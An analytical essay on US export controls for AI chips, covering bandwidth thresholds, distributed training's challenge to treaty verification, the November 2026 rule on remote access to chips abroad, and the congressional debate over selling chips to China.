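An "ordinary" buyer here is one that is not on the Entity List, has no military use in mind and is not building a supercomputer. Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a licence for certain items if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applied only to China and Macau until BIS extended it to the D:5 countries in 2023. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 × 10^15 operations a second at 64 bits, or 200 × 10^15 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, enough space for about 400 racks. Roughly 1,500 H200s reach the 64-bit threshold.

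The supercomputer rule applies only to the entries it names, which include 3A991 (chips) and 4A003, 4A994 and 5A002 (computers, assemblies and components), but not 5A991. A supplier who knows that an order is for a Chinese supercomputer therefore needs a licence for bare switch chips and probably for encrypting network cards, but on the text of the rule could ship a finished Ethernet switch without one.

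### The 600-gigabyte test

BIS once tried to control the links between chips through the first version of 3A090. The 2022 limit of 600 gigabytes a second applied to the total traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic to its memory. The A100 reached that figure with twelve NVLink connections at 50 gigabytes a second each.

Nvidia cut the total NVLink bandwidth of both the A800 and the H800 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H100, on which the H800 is based, has 900. Each chip's connection to the server's main processor adds 64 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, which brings their totals to 464 and 528. Both were still below the limit, so Nvidia did not have to reduce the chips' computing speed.

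By 2023 BIS had learned that such chips could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and that October it removed the bandwidth test from 3A090, as National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) reported. Companies had also complained about the complexity of the 2022 rule, and BIS told them it was changing 3A090 to simplify the calculations. The old test remains only in 3A991.p.2, with a lower threshold of 150 gigabytes a second and hardly any licence requirements.

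### How long an exchange takes

The 600-gigabyte test had less effect than BIS intended, as an example shows. Suppose several chips each hold a copy of a model with 70 billion parameters. After each training step, they average their gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes. In the usual method, each chip sends nearly 140 gigabytes while the chips add up the gradients and nearly 140 more while they distribute the totals, or about 280 gigabytes in all.

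| Link | Speed in one direction (GB/s) | Time to move 280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 | 0.6 seconds |
| NVLink on an A800 or H800 | 200 | 1.4 seconds |
| 400-gigabit network card | 50 | 5.6 seconds |
| 1-gigabit internet line | 0.125 | 37 minutes |

How much these times slow training depends on how long the chips spend computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. eCFR also derives this figure in its note on model weights. If 1,000 H100s process 4 million tokens per step at 40 per cent of full speed, each step takes about four seconds. An exchange of 5.6 seconds would more than double that, and one of 37 minutes would leave the chips idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

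Developers avoid most of this delay by dividing the model among the eight chips in a server. They have to divide a 70-billion-parameter model anyway, because it does not fit in the memory of one H100. Each chip then exchanges gradients only for its own eighth of the model, which takes about 0.7 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second, and much of that exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating. Dividing the model adds a lot of traffic inside the server, but the NVLink connections there are fast.

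The H800 was slower only at moving data between chips in the same server. Its buyers could attach the same network cards and switches as anyone else. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers avoided splitting single layers across chips and sent each token to at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores, about 15 per cent, for moving data, which gives some idea of how much the limited bandwidth held them back. DeepSeek had to do a lot of difficult engineering, but it still produced a model close to the American frontier of the time.

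### Bandwidth limits as a physical control

Bandwidth limits could also be used to halt or limit AI training. Exchanging gradients during training takes far more data than sending answers to users, so a cap on the bandwidth of a cluster's external links could in principle prevent large training runs while still allowing finished models to serve users.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. They argue that governments could set this up with minor changes to existing technology. It would require only control over the cables and inspectors with physical access to the site, who would not need to see any of the operator's code. A more ambitious version, known as a fixed set, would require secure circuits on or beside each chip, so that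 the chip could identify the others in its group and block fast connections to any chip outside it.

Sending gradients takes far more bandwidth than sending text. If each of the 128 chips writes 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the whole group sends about half a megabyte a second. With a limit of one megabyte a second, moving 280 gigabytes of gradients to another group would take more than three days. The limit would also hinder some legitimate work. Video and images need much more bandwidth than text. Loading a new 140-gigabyte model would take 39 hours, so operators would probably bring new models in on disks under supervision.

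The group of chips must also be too small to do dangerous training by itself. At 40 per cent of full speed, 128 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly a sixth of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. The same number of B200s could do more than twice as much. A limit on the group's total computing power would stay effective for longer than a limit on the number of chips, because each new generation of chips is faster.

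*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link), but only one of the eight proposes gathering chips into monitored facilities. This makes the limits hard to enforce, because someone has to check that no cables are added.

Reinforcement learning creates another problem. A model trained this way attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which are ordinary text. A bandwidth limit that lets answers reach users would therefore also let attempts reach an undeclared site that does the learning. New weights could reach the restricted groups only slowly, so those groups would be using an increasingly outdated copy of the model, but they could still do much of the work. In May 2025 the company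 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it had trained in this way on computers scattered around the world.

### Training that communicates rarely

Even ordinary training no longer requires an exchange after every step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the groups combine their total changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups send 500 times less data.

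In the worked example, this makes the 1-gigabit line look much more workable. Two sites with 1,000 H100s each would compute for about 35 minutes and then need 37 minutes to exchange their changes. If they compressed each number from 16 bits to four, the exchange would take a little over nine minutes. They could also keep training while the data moved.

The open question is how much learning the groups lose by drifting apart between exchanges. So far the loss seems modest:

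- In January 2025 Google DeepMind reported that an improved version of DiLoCo reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, in tests on models with up to 4 billion parameters.
- In March 2025 Google researchers tested the method on models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that it compared better with ordinary training as the models grew.
- In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by volunteers over the internet. Each exchange included only a few per cent of the values, stored at two bits each. The developers reported that the chips were computing more than 90 per cent of the time.

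Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the same six-operations rule. That is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and far below what leading developers use, so nobody has shown that the method works at their scale. But INTELLECT-1, the largest well-known run of this kind in late 2024, had only 10 billion parameters. A treaty that relied on bandwidth limits would have to assume the techniques will keep improving.

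Compression on this scale could also weaken a bandwidth limit on the 128-chip groups. It would shrink each update for a 70-billion-parameter model to about 2 gigabytes, which a group could send in a little over half an hour at one megabyte a second. Receiving separate updates from 20 other groups would take about 11 hours, but if an outside server combined and recompressed them first, a full exchange might take about an hour. In that time, each group could complete roughly 1,000 steps of half a million tokens each. That is somewhat more steps than the published runs have taken between exchanges, and the second round of compression might harm training. A limit of one megabyte a second would therefore slow such a run considerably but might not stop it. A safer limit would be close to the half a megabyte a second that the text itself requires, and inspectors would still have to worry about updates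 disguised as text.

Scher and Thiergart consider distributed training a serious problem for any system that exempts small data centres. They warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a state breaking an agreement would have good reason to train this way. They therefore recommend that governments focus on tracking chips and search for secret data centres as a supplement.

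### The number of chips

Defenders of hardware controls reply that communicating less often reduces the bandwidth a training run needs, but not the computation. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 H100s a full year at 40 per cent of full speed, whether the chips are in one building or eighty. If training this way is less efficient, the run needs more computation. Each group of chips must also hold a complete copy of the model and its working data, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. For a model with a trillion parameters, that fills the memory of 200 H100s. Developers could split a single copy across slow links, but the chips would then again have to exchange data during every step.

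I think the reply is right about large runs but much weaker for small ones. A run of 10^25 operations needs only about 800 H100s for a year, so a government that set its threshold there would have to account for very small groups of chips.

 

Searching for the buildings would not help much with sites that small. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 100 chips would draw about a hundredth of that. The reply therefore depends on governments knowing who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Smaller known companies and Chinese owners hold some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips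 still have no known owner. Even the low end of that range is many times what a run of 10^26 operations would need.

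## Computing rented from data centres abroad

A record of who owns each chip would not show who uses it, because data centres rent out computing power over the network. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore without anyone needing a licence.

### How renting escaped the controls

In 2009 BIS advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", reasoning that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. A 2014 opinion took the same approach to customers who run software on a provider's machines without downloading it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the 2009 advice as widely cited.

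BIS came closer to addressing the problem in October 2023 with the headquarters test, which covered chips sent "to or for" a company from Macau or a D:5 country. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the test as a way to stop such firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. But a subsidiary could rent computing instead of buying chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

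In response, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "AI", because of an executive order.

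### The limit of 12 million TPP

The main addition to the EAR is section 744.24, which attaches a licence requirement to the hardware. A seller needs a licence to send AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are the companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in the group. For the H100:

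12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A tenant with 757 H100s is therefore just under the limit, and the 758th chip takes it over. National Law Review did the same division for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

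It calculated that four racks of 72 B300s each would be needed, using a TPP of 54,000 per chip. If each chip performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, its TPP is 60,000 and three racks are enough. A tenant with exactly three racks would need to know which figure BIS accepts.

The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year without a licence. In a year at 40 per cent of full speed, 757 H100s perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than the 10^25 at which the EU's extra duties begin. The limit applies to capacity, whatever the length of the lease, so a tenant with 3,000 H100s for a month exceeds it despite getting a third as much computing as a tenant who stays under it with 750 for a year.

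Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a tenant's chips between buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), these are facilities on a physical or digital network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

The requirement does not apply if the data centre supplies the computing only for "commercial recommender systems" and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video in an app. The definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The same chips can run both recommender systems and generative AI, so the exception depends on the tenant using them as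 promised.

No licence exceptions apply to section 744.24 unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on purchases. If the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company wants to buy B200s, officials start from a presumption of denial, but not if it wants to rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

The new section does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia.

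### What sellers and operators have to find out

Under the older rules, a server builder could sell to a foreign data centre without learning much about the data centre's customers. BIS now expects the seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks those customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

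The checks must also cover the customers' own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the section covers a customer from outside the D:5 countries if it is training models for a company from a D:5 country, taking part in training them, or "providing SI models" to such a company. Read literally, the last phrase could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and sells access to its model to a firm in Shanghai. BIS will have to clarify this if it does not want to restrict ordinary sales of AI services.

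A data centre operator may need a licence after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in exporting them. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves a chip. An operator therefore needs a licence before it increases a Chinese tenant's allocation from 700 H100s to 800. Sellers must warn their customers about this requirement. Foreign server builders also lose the usual exemption for products with little American content if they know of the prohibited use.

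### Licences for five countries, and the Emirates

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which AI chips need a licence, whoever will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Officials review these applications case by case and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

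A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, due on the first business day of the following month. A second article in National Law Review (2026) lists their contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports would help a government build a register of chips, but the list does not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not identify a particular chip from the reports alone. By late November, BIS had posted filing instructions on its home page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, and warned that they may change.

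Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it names import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

The rules are looser for the United Arab Emirates. Exporters had needed a licence for AI chips going there since 2023, but BIS eased its controls on the country in July 2026, and the November rule keeps that change. Holland & Knight reports that transactions involving only certain preapproved entities need no licence, and A&O Shearman reports that BIS applies a presumption of approval to other transactions. The 12 million TPP limit still applies to data centres in the Emirates, as it does everywhere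 abroad.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s, which it imported in 2025. Since March 2026 it has rented 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou, which uses them to train language models. The other 3,000 serve European and Malaysian customers.

The tenant has access to 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. Because the lease began before the rule, the operator has 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. The operator must have the licence by then, and a pending application is not enough. If BIS refuses or does not decide in time, the operator can cut the tenant to 757 chips or end the lease. If it keeps providing all 1,000 chips without a licence, it faces "future export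 restrictions", which could be very serious for a business that has to buy new chips every few years.

Now suppose the operator orders 500 B200s from an American server builder, all for its European customers. The builder needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. While the Hangzhou company's lease continues, the builder also needs one under section 744.24, because the test is what the data centre provides to Chinese companies, regardless of who will use the new chips. One large Chinese tenant can therefore delay deliveries meant for other customers. Chips already in transit on 19 November could be delivered under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

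Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The tenant rents 757 H100s | Under the limit, unless BIS adds other Chinese tenants |
| It rents 600 in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Singapore | Still over the limit |
| A Malaysian start-up rents the 1,000 chips to train a model for the Hangzhou company | Still over the limit |
| The tenant only ranks products for an online shop | Exempt under section 744.24, with a report to BIS |
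| The operator belongs to an American cloud company | The B200s need no licence for Malaysia, with monthly reports, but section 744.24 still applies |
| The tenant rents 2,500 of the 4,000 chips | BIS may argue that the 2025 export already needed a licence |

### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

The last row of the table comes from the most disputed part of the rule. In the rule's introduction, BIS claims that the 2023 requirement always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, because of the words "for an entity". Holland & Knight quotes two examples from BIS. In one, the Chinese company bought the chips, directly or through others. In the other, it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the data centre's total computing. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily.

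The two tests can give opposite results. A Chinese tenant using 60 of a site's 100 H100s has less than a tenth of the new limit but more than half of the site's computing, so the older requirement applies. A tenant using 40,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s has less than half of the computing but about 53 times the new limit.

There is something to be said for BIS's reading. "For" presumably adds something to "to", and a data centre that somebody builds for a single Chinese tenant is, in the ordinary sense, for that tenant. But the 2023 text has no figure of 50 per cent, and BIS had told the industry for years that computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement warning that a licence might be necessary when rented chips train models for Chinese parties, but it tied the warning to weapons and military-intelligence uses. WilmerHale adds that BIS had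 supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS would hardly have needed the bill for leases that it already controlled. (Whether the existing statute lets BIS regulate a service at all is a separate dispute.)

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable". The claims look strongest where a Chinese company ordered the chips through an intermediary, and weakest where it became the largest customer of an independent cloud company. In either case, it would matter what the seller knew at the time of the export.

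### Chip designers, foundries and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company could also get around the limits on Nvidia's chips by designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them. Under the January 2025 foundry rule, a foundry or an approved packaging company could clear such a chip by attesting to a low transistor count. The November rule removes both options for designers from countries to which AI chip exports need a licence, including the five new ones, and for designers with a parent company in one of those countries. These designers now generally need to be approved or authorised by BIS. Foundries and packaging companies now also need a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer that is not approved or authorised.

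The change also affects firms outside China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. If an Israeli start-up designs a 20-billion-transistor chip, TSMC can no longer clear it just by doing the packaging itself and attesting to the transistor count.

Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned companies in February 2026 that this or a later administration could still enforce the AI Diffusion Rule while it remained in the regulations. The rule has since been repealed, so an administration that wanted country ceilings again would have to write a new one. The repeal also removed the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which it relies on to control chips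 made in Taiwan.

### What the rule leaves open

The 90-day deadline applies to data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power, but BIS did not define the phrase. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think it probably means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale also notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that only continues an old lease exports nothing and does not change the use, so it is unclear what prohibition the operator would be violating on 18 February.

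It is also unclear whether BIS adds up the computing rented by separate Chinese tenants. The introduction to the rule refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity". If each tenant has its own limit, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, about 111 million TPP in total, without a licence under section 744.24. If BIS adds them together, the second tenant would take the data centre over the limit, and operators would have to ration computing among their Chinese customers.

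Ownership raises a similar problem. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the checks that BIS expects also cover control. For example, a Chinese investor might own 30 per cent of a Singapore start-up and have a veto over its budget. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to take such control into account. A cautious seller might refuse the customer rather than find out whether that is right.

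The definition of linked data centres has a weakness that matters more for a pause. It covers sites that operate as a unified whole, and an operator normally knows which of its own sites do. But a tenant could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and link them itself, using methods that let groups of chips train for hundreds of steps between exchanges of data. It would then have 7,500 chips, nearly enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a year. BIS might argue that the tenant had linked the sites digitally, but each operator would see a customer below the limit, and the operators' suppliers would probably lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

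## The case for denying chips to China and the case for selling them

Many members of Congress want to close gaps like these by law, while Nvidia and much of the Trump administration have argued since 2025 for selling China more. The dispute is mostly about Nvidia's H200 and the chips below it. President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping the company's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) and newer Vera Rubin chips from China, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the highest-end chips should go to American companies.

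### The case for denial

Supporters of denial believe China has the engineers, electricity and money to compete in AI but too few chips, and they often cite Chinese developers as evidence. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, quotes an AI leader at Alibaba who thought American computing might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or ten to a hundred times. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. If these developers are right, each chip sold eases the shortage that holds Chinese laboratories back most. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that large sales of the H200 or a cut-down Blackwell chip would remove much of the American lead in new computing power.

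The sales could be large. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November 2026 that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in the six months from December 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). If all were H200s, they could complete more than a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations in a year. But some may have been weaker, and the buyers may not have received all of them. Nvidia has since told investors that it stopped selling H200s under these licences.

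Supporters of the controls also argue that chips sold to Chinese companies end up serving the Chinese military. The approvals included thousands of chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently and that the Chinese military later used those models. Nvidia answered that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Moolenaar accused Nvidia in December of "a pattern of disregard for national security".

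Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, adds that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he describes a race with the Chinese Communist Party whose winner will determine "the future of global military superiority".

His main Democratic ally, Elizabeth Warren, has a different view of AI itself. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she calls for the country to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She adds that people who disagree about regulation can still agree to keep American AI technology from the Chinese military. The bills therefore have support both from people who want American developers to go faster and from at least one senator who wants limits on them.

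### The case for selling

Huang mainly argues that a ban gives Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece largely sympathetic to the bills, calls this the strongest argument against them. Designing a chip costs a great deal up front, and a company with guaranteed customers can spread that cost, find its mistakes and pay for the next version. Huawei could later sell the improved chips in other countries.

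Software makes the home market more valuable. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving a large program to another company's chips takes work. Huang often points out that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they have to write for Huawei's chips, other countries will find it easier to use those chips too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 in July 2025 by saying he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping back the best ones. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument about Huawei's market share.

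Sales also bring in money. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China, around 13 per cent of its revenue and more than the roughly $13 billion it spent on research and development. In the three months to October 2026, it earned only $2.4 billion there, from less advanced chips. When Trump approved the H200 sales, he said they would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, since the government would take 25 per cent.

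Supporters of sales think the official controls on the H200 are enough. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that a "lengthy and robust set of licence conditions" had protected national security. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the department had shown its proposed conditions to Nvidia, which passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comment. It isn't clear whether officials adopted any of the changes these companies wanted.

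### What each side accepts, and the facts in dispute

Each side accepts part of the other's case. Supporters of denial agree that allies should build on American technology. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, states that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. Huang accepts that export compliance is essential to national security. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged at the Senate hearing that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia knowingly took part.

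The most important factual dispute is whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. As an invented example, suppose Chinese companies want the equivalent of 2 million H100s next year, Chinese factories can make 500,000, and Nvidia sells another million. Huawei and its Chinese competitors still sell everything they make, and the supply of new computing triples to 1.5 million. If the factories could make 2 million, Nvidia's million would replace Chinese chips instead. The total would stay at 2 million, and the Chinese chipmakers would lose half their sales. The case for denial is strongest in the first situation and the case for selling in the second, so both depend on how many chips China can make.

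Even in the first situation, if competition from Nvidia forced Huawei to cut its prices and left it less to invest, the Chinese government could make up the difference with subsidies or tell companies to buy Chinese chips. Lawfare, a national security publication, notes that China has both approved and restricted imports of the disputed chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. This seriously weakens the argument that sales slow Huawei, because Huawei keeps its protected market if Beijing restricts American chips anyway.

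Neither side says much about how the effects of a ban depend on chip supply. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell any chip it withholds from China to someone else, so a ban costs it little and the argument about research funding fails. When chips are plentiful, a ban does reduce Nvidia's revenue, but Banks's argument fails because American buyers aren't waiting behind Chinese ones. Demand for AI chips was very high in 2026 and memory was in short supply, which favours Banks on both points for now.

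Supporters of sales also think smuggling proves that people can evade export controls and would evade tighter ones too. Supporters of denial reply that an imperfect ban still slows China, and that Nvidia has little credibility when it calls the risk of smuggling exaggerated, because its own chips have been smuggled.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act less than two weeks after Trump approved the H200 sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). His committee advanced it 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a Senate bill of the same name in April (U.S. Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In June Mast offered a version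 as an amendment to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

The April and June texts divide chips into the same two performance tiers. The lower tier, "covered" chips, includes everything in 3A090 and 4A090. It also includes chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700. The H20 falls just below the limits in 3A090 but is covered because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second.

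The upper tier, "restricted" chips, includes any chip that meets one of three tests:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 21 or more;
- a first sale date after 1 January 2026 and performance above the limits for processors in 3A090.

The third test makes the bill much stricter than the January 2026 rule, which allows case-by-case review of some future chips. Under the bill, the best American chips that China could legally buy would stay roughly at the level of the H200 and MI325X, however fast newer chips became.

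| Chip | January 2026 rule | April and June texts of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Below the limits in 3A090 | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 or AMD MI325X | Case-by-case review | Covered |
| Half a B200, sold as a new chip | Possibly case-by-case review | Restricted |
| Nvidia B200 | Presumption of denial | Restricted |
| New data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 | Possibly case-by-case review | Restricted |

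The half-B200 would meet the second and third tests. It would be new, and its density would be about 22, given a TPP of 18,000 and a die the size of the H100's. Both tiers exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming cards would remain under BIS's existing rules.

BIS would have to refuse every licence for a restricted chip if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, was based in China or another "country of concern". It could license covered chips, but only after sending Congress the application and several certifications at least 30 days in advance (60 days in high summer). BIS would have to certify that there are enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. If local law obliges companies to help the security services, as Chinese law does, BIS would have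 to explain how the licence deals with that. It would also have to certify that the sale won't harm the American lead in total installed computing. A strict reading of this requirement could rule out almost any large sale to China, since every chip China receives narrows the lead slightly.

#### Congress's power to block a licence

Under the June text, BIS may not issue the licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. In a January statement, FDD Action compares this with the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. A resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and the licence would come from his own administration. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions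 and the Senate failed to override him.

The arms-sales law gives joint resolutions against a sale a fast route to a Senate vote, but the June text of the AI Overwatch Act does not. The Senate's April version has the 30-day wait but no provision for a joint resolution. Congress can pass a law against a sale without either version, but the bill would give it warning, documents and time to put pressure on the administration.

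#### The temporary ban and the exemption for American companies

The bill's other provisions could have more effect. Both texts cancel existing licences for covered chips going to these buyers. They also require BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must address whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones, which is the main factual dispute between the two sides. But neither text sets a deadline, so an administration could submit the strategy quickly to resume sales or delay it indefinitely to block them.

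The bill would also make it easier to send chips to most other countries. American companies that BIS designates as trusted could install chips in their own data centres abroad without the main licences, except in Hong Kong, Macau and the D:5 countries. To qualify, they would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, meet security standards and undergo annual audits or attest that they comply. The exemption does not mention section 744.24, the November rule on rented computing, so these companies would apparently still need a licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

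Lawmakers have since changed the bill. The April and June texts set no end date for the ban on restricted chips, but Banks's July summary of the Senate defence-bill version says the ban would last 18 months. *Tech* (2026), a press report on Banks's website, describes this as a cut from two years. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, Mast said in November that the White House had added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. These provisions could matter a good deal, because a statute could settle lawyers' dispute over whether existing law lets BIS regulate rented computing.

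### The Chip Security Act and location technology

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, but accounts of its requirements differ. The Business Times says it requires location tracking. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, refers more generally to security mechanisms that detect smuggling. A June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee also refers to "required chip security mechanisms". It calls for feedback to ensure that the mechanisms work at scale and respect privacy, and for a report to Congress within 210 days of enactment.

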